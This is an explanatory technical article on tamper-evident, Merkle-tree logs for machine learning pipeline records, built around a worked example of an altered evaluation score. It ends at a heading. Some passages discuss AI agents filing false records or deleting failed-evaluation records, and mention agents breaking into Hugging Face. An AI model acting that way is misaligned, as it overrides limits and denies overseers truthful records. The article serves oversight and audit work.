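# Tamper-evident append-only logs for machine learning pipeline records

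## What a tamper-evident log shows about a training pipeline, and what it does not

In a tamper-evident append-only log, the operator can add entries, but anyone who alters or removes an old one leaves evidence that outsiders can check without trusting the operator. Web browsers use such logs to police the certificates that identify websites. The same technique suits records of which data went into a machine learning model, which code trained it, how it scored on its tests and who decided to release it.

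A training pipeline is the series of steps, many of them automated, that turns data and code into a finished model. Each step can leave a pipeline record, a structured statement that the step happened, with its inputs, outputs and author. Take an invented company that fine-tunes an existing language model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, so that it answers questions about medicines. Its pipeline leaves eight records:

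1. the version of the training data
2. the version of the training code
3. the settings, such as the number of training steps
4. the existing model from which training started
5. the training run, with its start, its end and the machines
6. the model checkpoint that came out of it, meaning the weights saved at that point
7. the evaluation, a score of 0.71 on a test of safe answers
8. the release decision, with the name of the person who took it

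Together, these records give the model's lineage, the chain that links a released model to everything that went into it. Engineers use them to find out why a new version behaves worse than the last one. The manager responsible for record 8 relies on record 7. Customers, regulators and outside assessors come later, sometimes by months, and mostly see what the company shows them.

Teams commonly keep such records in plain log files or in an experiment tracker, a program that stores the settings and scores of each run in a database. This is usually good enough for engineers debugging their own work, but it is weak evidence for anyone else, because a database administrator can change a score from 0.71 to 0.91 with one command. The tracker may also store a history of edits, but an administrator with full control can edit that too. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta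 (1991) explained that people trust paper records because tampering leaves marks and because an impartial second party has seen them, whereas a digital file can be changed without leaving a mark on the disk.

### An altered evaluation score

Suppose the company released its model with a score of 0.71, although its own rule requires at least 0.85. Two months later a customer complains. An employee who wants the release to appear to have met the rule opens the tracker and changes the 0.71 in record 7 to 0.91.

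The basic tool for detecting changes to a record is a hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint of data. A public formula takes a record of any size and returns a string of bits (256 of them for SHA-256, a common choice). Changing one digit of the record gives an entirely different string, and finding two records with the same hash is computationally infeasible, though what counts as infeasible changes over time. Russ Cox recounts in *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) that the older function SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995 but broke in 2017, when researchers demonstrated a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. He expects SHA-256 to break eventually too.

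If the company stores the hash of record 7 beside the record, the employee can compute the hash of the new version and overwrite the old hash, so the record and its hash match again.

A digital signature protects the record somewhat better. The signer uses a private key to produce a tag for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the tag was made for that message with that private key. If the evaluation system signs record 7 with a key that the employee cannot use, the altered record fails the check. But if the employee runs the system that holds the key, they can have it sign 0.91 even though it already signed 0.71. A reader who sees one signed statement cannot tell whether the keyholder signed a different one earlier.

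A tamper-evident log arranges the hashes of its records in a Merkle tree, whose top hash, the root, depends on every record and on their order. The operator signs the root together with the number of records to produce a signed tree head. Changing record 7 now changes the root, so the employee has to rebuild the tree and sign a new head. With full control of the server and the key, the employee can do this in a moment, and a check that uses only what is on the company's machines will find nothing wrong with the new log.

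A copy of the old head, kept where the employee cannot reach it, exposes the alteration. Suppose a customer's auditor saved one on the day of the release. The auditor then holds two heads signed by the company for a log of eight records, with different roots. An operator that never rewrites its log cannot produce such a pair, and the company can disown it only by claiming that somebody took over its signing key. If the log has grown since the release, the auditor asks for a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that the later log contains the earlier one unchanged. The company cannot supply one. The auditor cannot tell from the two roots which record changed or what it used to contain. For that, somebody must have kept the original record 7 and its inclusion proof, the hashes that connect it to the old root. Anyone can then use them to show that the log once held 0.71.

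A tamper-evident log can reveal changes but does not prevent them. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) consider it impractical to stop an operator from destroying or altering the digital records in its custody, so they aim for detection, which works only if someone examines the log. If an auditor fetches their first head after an alteration, the altered log will pass every check. The company can also change records newer than the last head it handed out without being detected, so a company that hands out a head once a week has up to a week to rewrite them.

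### From the lab notebook to public certificate logs

Reliance on an outside party predates the cryptography. Haber and Stornetta started from the inventor's lab notebook, which had numbered pages sewn into the binding, no blanks, and sometimes a notary's stamp. Their first digital equivalent was a service that keeps a dated copy of each document, but this exposes the document to the service and takes a lot of storage. Sending only the hash solves both problems, but the service could still collude with a client to issue a false date.

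Their remedy was to chain the certificates together. The certificate for the *n*th request contains its number, the time *t*, the client's identity, the submitted hash *y* and some linking information *L*:

C(n) = (n, t(n), id(n), y(n); L(n)), where L(n) = (t(n−1), id(n−1), y(n−1), H(L(n−1)))

H is a hash function. L(n) contains a hash of L(n−1), which contains a hash of L(n−2), and so on, so each certificate depends on all the earlier ones. A service cannot later insert a backdated document between requests 40 and 41 without contradicting client 41's certificate, which names request 40 as its predecessor. The only remaining fraud, as Haber and Stornetta acknowledged, is to build a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

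They also described a scheme with no central service. An unpredictable computation on the document's hash selects *k* other clients, each of whom must sign the hash with the time. A forger needs a hash that selects only corrupt clients, and if a fraction ε of the clients is corrupt, finding one takes about ε^(−k) attempts. If 90% of clients are corrupt and *k* is 500, that is more than 10^22 attempts.

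A year later, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) stated the principle behind both schemes. To establish that a document existed before a given moment, one has to cause an event that depends on the document and that others can observe. Their paper also introduced hash trees, which made certificates easier to store and verify. *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, a further abstract by Haber and Stornetta, bases the scheme's security on one-way hash functions and on certain hash values staying reliably available. The auditor's saved tree head serves as such a hash value.

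Crosby and Wallach moved from dating single documents to checking whole logs written by a single untrusted operator. In their model, clients submit events, a logger stores them, and auditors repeatedly ask the logger to prove that a given event is still present and that today's log extends yesterday's. Much of their contribution was to make these checks efficient. For a log of 80 million events, a plain hash chain might need an 800-megabyte trace to prove that one event is present, while their Merkle tree needs about 3 kilobytes, which is small enough for auditors to request proofs continually. Nordberg (2014), in *Auditable logs?*, pointed out to a cryptography mailing list that Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, uses Merkle trees of this kind.

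### Integrity, completeness and truth

People who call a set of records reliable may mean that no record has changed since it entered the log (integrity), that no record is missing (completeness), or that each record was correct when its author wrote it (truth). A log on its own supports only integrity, and only if an outside party holds an earlier tree head.

A tamper-evident log can reveal only changes made after a record is logged. If the evaluation ends on Monday and record 7 reaches the log on Friday, the record was an ordinary editable file for four days. Haber and Stornetta saw the same limit in timestamps, which show that a document existed by a certain date but not how much earlier someone wrote it. They noted an exception for cases where the stamping is part of the event, such as a telephone switch that cannot process the next call without linking information from the previous one.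 A pipeline can do the same by not starting a step until the log has accepted the previous step's record.

A tamper-evident log does not show that the records are complete. Suppose the company ran its safety test six times and submitted only the best result. The log would hold one unaltered evaluation, and its entries would run from 1 to 8 without a gap, because numbering exposes the removal of an entry but not the failure to submit one. Crosby and Wallach mention insiders who perform "unlogged activities" as well as those who tamper with recorded history, but their proofs cover only the tampering.

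Completeness has to come from how the pipeline is built. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) treats it as a separate goal in a logging system for AI agents (programs in which a language model takes actions on a computer). A trusted core program sits between the agents and everything they may change, and it logs each action that passes through it. If the core works as designed, the log includes all of these actions, but there is no such guarantee for actions that bypass the core.

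A tamper-evident log also does not show whether a recorded result is true. The evaluation script may have a bug, the test questions may have leaked into the training data, or somebody may have typed in a false score. If the true score is 0.71 but 0.91 is entered, the log preserves 0.91. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious client "could insert garbage". The log does fix the false statement's wording and its place in the order, which is of some use to an investigator because the person who entered it cannot replace it without detection when other evidence turns up.

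Promotional descriptions tend to conflate accuracy, immutability and verifiability. Transparency.dev's *Trust your data with a tamper-evident log*, from a community that promotes these systems, describes such a log as storing an "accurate, immutable and verifiable history". "Verifiable" is fair, but "immutable" is imprecise because the operator can still alter the data at the risk of being discovered. "Accurate" is wrong unless something other than the log ensures that the entries are true. The same page warns that people often put everything in the log "and stop there", without deciding who will verify the contents.

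### Who might interfere

The value of an outside tree head depends a good deal on who wants to change the records and what that party controls.

An outsider who breaks into the log server may want to erase traces of the break-in or plant a false record. Older designs addressed roughly this case. They relied on the operator being honest until the compromise, and they protected only the entries made before it. That is still useful for a training pipeline, because if an intruder alters the records of last month's model, people can detect the change.

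An employee starts with legitimate access and knows which of the eight records matters. Splitting the work helps, because if one person runs the evaluation and another controls the signing key, changing the score takes two people.

The operator, meaning the company acting as a whole, is harder to deal with because it controls the database, the keys, the software and the choice of what to submit. It can also show the regulator one version of the log and its customers another, which is called a split view. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* explains why a split view is hard to sustain. A reader who remembers the last head will accept only a log that extends it, so the operator must keep that reader on the false version forever. Readers have to compare heads to discover the split, but a single comparison between two readers who were shown different versions is enough.

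An AI agent with write access can edit code, start training runs and file the records of its own work. Zhang treats agents as untrusted and claims protection against those that act as ordinary users of the system. The design does not cover an adversary with root access, meaning full administrative control of the machine, who can stop the logging program, modify the storage and rebuild the tree. The log's protection therefore depends more on an agent's permissions than on its intentions. An agent that can only submit records can still submit false ones, and an agent with root access has the same control over the log as the operator. An agent may also destroy evidence without meaning to deceive anyone, for example by deleting the records of five bad evaluations to free up space when told to clean up failed runs.

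### Outside assessors and a laboratory's own records

People outside the laboratories already work from such records. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive depending on need, which includes model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and access to monitoring systems and staff.

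The individual assessors' terms give them more access to the pipeline. According to OpenAI's descriptions, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research gets records of interventions in training, and METR gets checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks of access, starting in early December, to materials that include a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. The assessors can also test models themselves, but to learn what happened before they arrived, they depend heavily on what OpenAI's systems recorded and what OpenAI lets them see.

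Most of the public argument has been about the second of these. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it will publish which requests OpenAI approved and declined.

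Suppose a laboratory had recorded the hash of every transcript in a tamper-evident log as each run produced it, and an outsider had kept the tree heads. An assessor arriving in December could confirm that a transcript from the summer matches the one logged at the time. The assessor could also count the logged transcripts that the laboratory had not handed over. The log would not help the assessor detect runs that were never logged or see the internal messages.

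Reading a log's records takes far more work than checking their hashes. Outside researchers had six days on site in total to investigate the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones reports that there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated significantly below that of human researchers.

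## Deciding what to record and preparing it for the log

An outside assessor can check only what the pipeline wrote down, so before the company builds a log it has to settle what its eight records contain. A record 7 that gave a score of 0.71 for "the medicines model" would be of little use, because the company may have made a dozen versions of that model. The record has to identify one checkpoint, one set of test questions and one version of the evaluation script. Hashes do this better than names, since nobody can swap the file behind a hash without detection. In full, the record might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

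| Field | Content of record 7 |
|---|---|
| Statement type | in-toto Statement, version 1 |
| Subject, name | medicines model, step 20,000 |
| Subject, digest | SHA-256: 4be1…90c7 |
| Predicate type | evaluation result, version 1 |
| Predicate, test | safe answers, 100 questions, SHA-256: a27f…13d8 |
| Predicate, script | SHA-256: 58c0…ee41 |
| Predicate, score | "0.71" |
| Predicate, finished | 9 March 2026, 16:42:07 UTC |
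| Predicate, earlier record | record 6, SHA-256: d913…7a5e |

The layout follows the *Statement layer specification* of in-toto, a framework for recording the steps that produce a piece of software. A signed statement of this kind is called an attestation. The specification requires a statement type, at least one subject with its digest (hash), and a predicate type. The people who write the records decide what the predicate contains.

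Record 7 must include two hashes that are easy to confuse. The checkpoint's hash identifies the weights under test, while the hash of record 6 identifies the company's account of where those weights came from. Record 6 contains the hash of record 5, the training run, and record 5 contains the hashes of records 1 to 4. If someone later rewrites the settings in record 3, its hash no longer matches the one in record 5. Updating the hash in record 5 changes record 5's own hash, which then no longer matches the one in record 6, and so on up to the release decision. The links also fix the order, because the evaluation job cannot include the hash of record 6 before record 6 exists.

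Under the specification, software matches subjects purely by digest and may ignore the name. If a record lists digests from several hash functions, a match on any one of them is enough. A record that lists SHA-1 beside SHA-256 is therefore only as safe as SHA-1, unless the reader rejects SHA-1.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, sorts signed claims about models by content. An integrity claim ties a model to a hash (record 6), a provenance claim states the process and inputs that produced the model (record 5), and a property claim states another fact about it, such as a test score (record 7). Every claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A", and readers first decide whether they trust A and then check the signature. The guidance goes too far in adding that readers can then believe the contents, because a valid signature on a score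 of 0.91 shows only who vouched for it. It also claims that signing makes producers immune to accusations of negligence, which seems backwards because a signed false score is good evidence against the signer.

### One record per run, per epoch or per step

Each training step adjusts the model's weights using a small batch of examples. An epoch is one pass through all the data. The company could write one record for the whole run, one for each epoch or one for each step. If its run has two epochs and 20,000 steps, that would be 1, 2 or 20,000 records.

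The records need little storage. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report that an attestation with a single hash takes 558 bytes in *Sentry*, a system for checking models and data on the processors that train them. An attestation with a hash for each of the 932 layers of an image model takes about 295 kilobytes. One record per step would take up 11 megabytes for the whole run with a single hash, or 5.9 gigabytes with a hash for each layer.

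Hashing the weights at every step takes much longer. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) reports that hashing Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model that takes up 30 gigabytes, took about one second. Over 20,000 steps, this would add almost six hours. Llama-3.1-405B, at 2,276 gigabytes, took 32 minutes, so hashing it 20,000 times would take more than a year.

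As a compromise, the pipeline can hash the weights only when it saves a checkpoint anyway. It can write the small measurements from each step to an ordinary file and submit that file's hash to the log every hour. An employee could then rewrite at most about an hour of measurements undetected, instead of a whole run's.

Record 5 has a related weakness because it includes the end of the run. The pipeline cannot finish the record before then, so an abandoned run may leave no record at all. A company that wants abandoned runs to appear in the log has to log the start of each run separately.

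### Getting the same bytes every time

A hash function works on bytes, and there are many ways to turn one record into bytes. In JSON, a common text format for structured data, these two lines carry the same information:

`{"test":"safe answers","score":0.71}`

`{"score": 0.710, "test": "safe answers"}`

Two copies of a record have different hashes if they list the same fields in a different order. Suppose a company moves its tracker to a new database that exports the fields in alphabetical order. Every record may then fail the check against the log even though nobody has altered its contents, and an auditor cannot distinguish this failure from tampering by looking at the hashes.

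One remedy is a canonical form, a set of rules that allows only one way to write each record. The rules fix the order of the fields, the spacing, the character encoding and the format of numbers. Programs differ in how they round and print decimals, so storing the score as the text "0.71", as the table does, is safer. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends putting a model's list of file hashes into canonical form before signing it.

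The other remedy is to keep the exact bytes that the job hashed or signed. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) includes the commands for opening a signature file, which contains the signed statement as an encoded string. A verifier can decode that string and check it directly, without rebuilding the statement from a database. The company would do well to combine both remedies by writing each record in canonical form, keeping those bytes, and treating the database copy as a convenience.

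### Hashing a model of hundreds of gigabytes

A released model is usually a folder with several files of weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model reads. Red Hat points out that signing each file separately lets someone combine validly signed files from different versions into a model that nobody tested. A single hash over the whole folder prevents this, but then a reader who needs only one file has to hash all of them to verify it.

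A manifest solves both problems. It lists every file with its hash, and the company signs the list. Other records can then identify the whole model by a hash of the list, called the root hash. Record 7 gives the root hash as the subject's digest. Red Hat tried this on a small language model from IBM. After someone deleted the configuration file, verification failed with the message "Signature mismatch".

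For very large files, the software of Meiklejohn and colleagues adds another layer. It cuts a file into chunks C₁ to Cₙ of one gigabyte by default, hashes each chunk, and hashes the joined results:

H(H(C₁) ‖ H(C₂) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ))

The sign ‖ means joining end to end. Several processor cores can work on different chunks at once, which a plain hash of the file does not allow. The result depends on the chunk size, so the manifest has to include that size. Otherwise, an auditor who uses a different size will get a different hash for an unchanged file.

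On a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 gigabytes of memory, they measured these times:

| Model | Size in gigabytes | Hashing time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b | 14 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 1.1 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 262 | 157 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 | 1,941 |

The size grows ninefold between the second and third rows, but the time grows about 150-fold. The machine could hold the smaller models in memory, but it had to read the larger ones from disk. Disk speed is the main limit for the larger models, so a faster hash function would help little. Signing added only about half a second in each case. Saving a one-terabyte file took 69 minutes, and hashing it took another 13. This 19% overhead is tolerable for a pipeline that saves a few checkpoints a day.

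The hash should be computed as early as possible. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that a malicious insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication, so a signature made at publication may cover the altered version. It recommends signing at both points. As an example of insider interference, Meiklejohn and colleagues cite reports from October 2024 that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, dismissed an intern for interfering with a training process.

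### Checking models and data on the GPU

Even if a checkpoint is hashed early, somebody can still alter it on disk before the evaluation job loads it, so the job needs to hash it again to detect the change. Sentry does this after the weights have reached the memory of the GPU, the processor that trains and runs the model, which leaves little opportunity to change them between the check and their use. The method also suits systems that load files straight into GPU memory and bypass the main processor, where signing software normally does its hashing.

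A GPU runs thousands of small computations at once. Sentry has each one hash a block of 8,192 bytes, then combines the hashes in pairs until one is left, forming a Merkle tree. A model's layers are scattered across GPU memory. One version of Sentry first copies them into a single contiguous region, which takes as much extra memory as the model itself, or 8.6 gigabytes for the largest model that Gan and Ghodsi tested. Another version reads the layers in place and needs only 54 megabytes extra.

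Sentry can also hash each layer separately, which is useful for fine-tuning. If record 3 lists only the last four layers as changed by training, an auditor can compare the other layers' hashes in the original model and the checkpoint to see whether those layers stayed the same.

Training data is harder because pipelines shuffle it, and an ordinary hash of the stream would differ each time. Sentry uses a lattice hash, which adds up the hashes of the individual examples:

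LtHash(M₁, …, Mₖ) = h(M₁) + … + h(Mₖ) mod q

Each h(M) is a row of numbers, and the rows are added position by position. The sum is the same in any order, so Sentry can keep a running total for each data supplier as it processes the batches. After the last batch, it compares the totals with the suppliers' signed values. By then the model has already trained on the data, so in the first epoch Sentry can detect a tampered example but not keep it out of training. The sum also doesn't record the order in which the model saw the examples.

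Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, was up to 269 times faster on a GPU than on the main processor when they used the SHA-3 hash function. With the more common SHA-256, for which recent processors have special instructions, the same GPU was between 1.1 and 30 times faster. Their baseline also hashed the model sequentially, which took up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed a larger model in under a second by processing its parts in parallel, though on a bigger machine. A company that already hashes in parallel can therefore expect a speedup of less than 269 times.

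With batches of 32, authenticating data on the GPU took up 13% of the time for loading and preparing a set of images and 5% for a set of texts, compared with 41% and 76% on the main processor. These sets had only 40,000 to 50,000 training examples, and Sentry runs only on NVIDIA's GPUs. Sentry also assumes that whoever signs and verifies the data is honest, so it protects a company against tampering by others but does not protect outsiders from a company that modifies its own copy of Sentry.

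### Signing under the identity of a job

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains a common format for signed models called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, the signature sits in a separate file, so publishers do not have to repackage the model. The core of that file is an in-toto statement that lists the model's files and their hashes. An envelope around the statement adds the signature, and an outer bundle adds what a verifier needs, such as the certificate. Other formats would work, including the C2PA content-provenance manifests that the research system Atlas uses, but the Coalition for Secure AI recommends OMS because the alternatives do more than a signature requires.

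OMS works with ordinary long-lived keys. The trouble with such a key is that whoever steals it can sign in the company's name until somebody notices. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, replaces it with a key that a job uses once. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe the procedure, which for the evaluation job would run as follows:

1. The job obtains a token from an identity provider, a service that vouches for who or what is making a request.
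2. It generates a new pair of keys, one private and one public.
3. It sends the token and the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, which issues a certificate tying the key to the job's identity, typically for ten minutes.
4. It signs the record and submits the signature and the certificate to a public log, which returns an inclusion proof.
5. It discards the private key.

Anyone can still check the signature years later, because the log entry remains after the certificate has expired. The identity can belong to a person or to a particular automated job (a workload). An unattended pipeline has to supply its own token. In Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*, the signing tool opens a browser login page if it receives no token, and the record would then carry the name of whichever engineer logged in.

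This removes the long-lived key, but anyone who can run a job under the right identity can sign, including an employee who can edit the evaluation script and restart the job. The company may also run the identity provider itself. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users of its Granite models to check for an IBM address verified by an IBM identity service, so a successful check shows that IBM vouches for the files but provides no independent confirmation.

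The public log makes up for some of this. If the evaluation job signs 0.71 on Monday and 0.91 on Friday, the log records both signatures. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that every signing event is logged so that a rogue insider can't release a model under the company's name unnoticed. But this only works if someone at the company reads the entries.

### How far signing has spread

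NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. It signs them just before publication, so customers can detect later changes but not changes between training and publication. IBM still describes its signatures as experimental. Google's security team built a prototype with Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, that signs each model under the uploader's identity during the upload. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that model authors could keep using their usual upload tools.

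That convenience probably matters a good deal. Hugging Face has long let publishers sign uploads with keys they manage themselves, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research that found fewer than 2% of its models used this feature. The main public index of Python software dropped a similar option after few people used it and many of the signatures could not be verified.

These deployments correspond to the lowest of three maturity levels in the Coalition for Secure AI's guidance, where a signature ties a finished model to its publisher. At the middle level, signatures also link a model to the models and data it came from. The highest level adds structured records of how the model was made, which software can check against a company's rules. The eight records belong at the highest level, where the tools were least mature. In September 2025 the coalition still listed signed provenance as a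 future feature of the OMS software, so a company that wants to sign record 5 may have to design the format itself.

### What enters the log, and how to hide it

The log needs to hold only one hash per record. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the hashes for all eight records take 256 bytes. The records, manifests, weights and data stay in ordinary storage, where the company can delete personal data without changing the log. But the log cannot restore a lost record, so the company has to keep each record's exact bytes for as long as anybody might ask for them.

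A plain hash can also reveal data that was meant to be hidden. Suppose a customer receives record 7 with the score blacked out. The test has 100 questions, so there are 101 possible scores. The customer fills in each score in turn, hashes the resulting records and checks which hash appears in the log. The record that matches contains the hidden score, 0.71. This works even with a secure hash function, which prevents people from working backwards from a hash but not from testing a short list of guesses.

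A salted commitment makes guessing useless. Before logging record *m*, the company draws a random value *r* of 256 bits, called the salt, and logs

c = H(r ‖ m)

The customer can still write down all 101 versions of *m* but would also have to guess *r*, which has 2^256 possible values. To open the commitment, the company hands over *r* and *m*, and anyone can recompute *c*. The company cannot open the commitment to a different score, because that would require finding two inputs with the same hash.

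Each record needs a fresh salt. If records 6 and 7 shared one, a customer who learned the salt when the company opened record 6 could then test guesses about record 7 against its commitment. The company must also store the salts as carefully as the records, because it cannot open a commitment without the salt.

Signatures leak information in the same way as hashes. Anyone with the blacked-out record and the public key can test the published signature against the 101 candidates. A job that sends its signatures to a public log should therefore sign the commitment instead of the record. The links between records should also use commitments, or a reader of record 5 could test guesses about the settings in record 3.

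For training data, the company may want to answer questions about single items. With a published list of plain hashes, a newspaper could hash one of its articles and see whether the exact text was in the data, but so could every competitor with every public document. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a commitment that lets the company prove that an item is or is not in the set without revealing the others. One ingredient is a verifiable random function. The company holds a secret key *s*, publishes g^s, and turns each item *x* into

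y = H₁(x)^s

Here *g* is a fixed public element of a mathematical group in which recovering *s* from g^s is infeasible, and H₁ hashes an item to an element of that group. Outsiders cannot compute *y*, so they cannot test guesses. The company can prove that any single item's *y* is correct. The proof applies to the set the company committed to, which may differ from the data the training job read.

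### Records that fix too little

A record can be canonical, signed and salted and still fail to identify what the pipeline used. In the simplest case, record 1 names the file `train_v3.jsonl` without including its hash. If somebody later corrects a few hundred examples and saves the file under the same name, the log will correctly show that record 1 is unchanged, but an auditor who opens the file will read examples the model was not trained on.

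References to things that change have the same effect. A web address, the main branch of a code repository or a model version called "latest" may point to something else tomorrow. Attackers can exploit this with web addresses. Gan and Ghodsi cite work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who found that some public datasets consist of links, and that anyone who buys an expired domain can replace the content at the links that use it. The pipeline should download the data, hash it and record the hash with the address.

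Unrecorded preprocessing is harder to spot, because every hash in the records can be correct. Suppose a script run between records 1 and 5 removes duplicates, drops long answers and, because of a bug, discards all the examples about children's doses. Record 1 identifies the original data and record 5 identifies the run, but none of the records includes the script. The remedy is to hash the data again after the last preparation step and record the script's version and settings. Both are still needed when the data is checked on the GPU. Sentry hashes images before the pipeline crops, rotates and resizes them, so those steps cannot change its totals.

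## Building the log from a Merkle tree

The company now has eight salted commitments, one for each record, and has to store them so that outsiders can detect later changes. The simplest structure for this is a hash chain, in which each new hash also covers the previous one. Writing d1 to d8 for the commitments, the formula that Crosby and Wallach give for such chains becomes

C(i) = H(C(i−1) ‖ d(i)), where C(0) is empty

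Haber and Stornetta's linked certificates work on the same principle. An auditor who has kept the 32 bytes of C(8) can detect a change to any of the eight entries, because changing d7, for example, changes C(7) and therefore C(8). Removing an entry or swapping two also changes C(8).

If nobody outside the company has a copy of C(8), the chain offers no protection against whoever stores it. The employee who wants to hide the evaluation can delete record 7 and compute H(C(6) ‖ d8) as the new last hash, which leaves a chain of seven entries with no visible gap. A Merkle tree has the same weakness but takes much less work to check.

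To show that d3 is part of the chain ending in C(8), the company has to give the auditor C(2) and d3 through d8, because the auditor needs all of them to compute the last hash. In a chain of 1,048,576 entries, a randomly chosen entry has on average about 524,000 others after it, so the average proof is almost 17 megabytes. Crosby and Wallach conclude that chains are practical only for small logs, or where every auditor receives every entry anyway. A company with eight records per model and a single auditor might well manage with a chain, but it needs a tree once it also logs hourly measurements and dozens of customers each want to check one record.

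### From eight records to one root

Certificate logs use a tree defined by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. It closely resembles Crosby and Wallach's tree and works for any kind of data. There are two kinds of hash in it. A leaf is the hash of one entry, and a node is the hash of the two hashes below it:

L(i) = H(0x00 ‖ d(i))

N = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

Here 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values 0 and 1. To build the tree over *n* entries, the software splits the list after the first *k*, where *k* is the largest power of two smaller than *n*. It then splits each part by the same rule until only single entries remain. Eight entries split into four and four, and six split into four and two, so the number of entries alone determines the tree's shape. For the eight records, the tree looks like this:

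```
                     R8
             /                \
         N1-4                  N5-8
        /    \                /    \
     N1-2    N3-4          N5-6    N7-8
     /  \    /  \          /  \    /  \
    L1  L2  L3  L4        L5  L6  L7  L8
```

N5-6 is the node over records 5 and 6, and R8 is the root of the tree of size 8.

The prefix bytes keep anyone from passing off a node as a record. Without them, N7-8 would be H(L7 ‖ L8), the hash of a 64-byte string, and a dishonest operator could claim that this string was an entry. A log containing records 1 to 6 and then the string would have seven entries but the same root as the log of eight. A careful verifier could catch this by comparing the length of a proof with the signed number of entries, but with the prefixes, the two logs have different roots.

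### Proving that record 6 is in the log

Suppose a customer wants to confirm that the company logged the model checkpoint it is now selling. The company supplies record 6, its salt and three hashes: L5, N7-8 and N1-4. The customer first computes the commitment d6 from the record and the salt, and then works up the tree:

1. L6 = H(0x00 ‖ d6)
2. N5-6 = H(0x01 ‖ L5 ‖ L6)
3. N5-8 = H(0x01 ‖ N5-6 ‖ N7-8)
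4. R8 = H(0x01 ‖ N1-4 ‖ N5-8)

If the result equals the root in the signed tree head, record 6 is in the log. The three hashes don't have to be signed separately, because the check fails if they don't produce the signed root.

The calculation also confirms the record's position. If we count from zero, record 6 is number 5, which is 101 in binary. Reading these digits from right to left gives the order used in steps 2 to 4: a 1 means that the supplied hash goes on the left, and a 0 means that it goes on the right. If the company claimed that the same record was the fifth, the customer would join the hashes in a different order and get a different root. Trees whose size is not a power of two need one extra rule.

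### Proving that the log has only grown

Now suppose an auditor saved a head when the log had six records, just after training, and receives another after the release, when it has eight. A consistency proof has to show that the first six records are the same in both. The company supplies N1-4, N5-6 and N7-8, and the auditor computes both roots from them:

R6 = H(0x01 ‖ N1-4 ‖ N5-6)

R8 = H(0x01 ‖ N1-4 ‖ H(0x01 ‖ N5-6 ‖ N7-8))

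The auditor compares R6 with the saved head and R8 with the new one. If both match, both trees contain the same N1-4 and N5-6, the hashes that cover records 1 to 6, so those records have not changed. The auditor does not need to see the records.

The proof would be shorter if the auditor had saved a head at four records. That head's root would be N1-4 itself, so the company would only have to supply N5-8. Laurie and colleagues give an upper limit of ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes for a proof in a log of *n* entries.

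### Which checks fail after the score changes

Suppose the employee now changes the score in record 7 from 0.71 to 0.91 but does not update the tree. The altered record gives a different d7 and L7, so its inclusion proof no longer produces R8. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* warns that a reader who accepts the record without computing the proof will not notice the change.

If the employee also rebuilds the tree and signs a new head, what an auditor can detect depends on which head they saved:

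| Head the auditor saved | Check against the altered log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Inclusion of record 7 with a score of 0.91 | Passes |
| Size 6 | Consistency with the new head of size 8 | Passes |
| Size 8 | Root compared with the new head of size 8 | Fails |
| Size 8 | Consistency with a later head of size 9 | Fails |

The check from size 6 passes because the employee did not change the first six records, so only a head from size 7 or later protects the evaluation.

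In the last row, the proof is a single hash, L9. The auditor computes H(0x01 ‖ R8 ‖ L9) with the saved R8, but the company built its new tree on the altered root, so the result doesn't match the new root. To pass the check, the company would have to find another value for L9 that gives the new root, which is computationally infeasible.

### Larger logs

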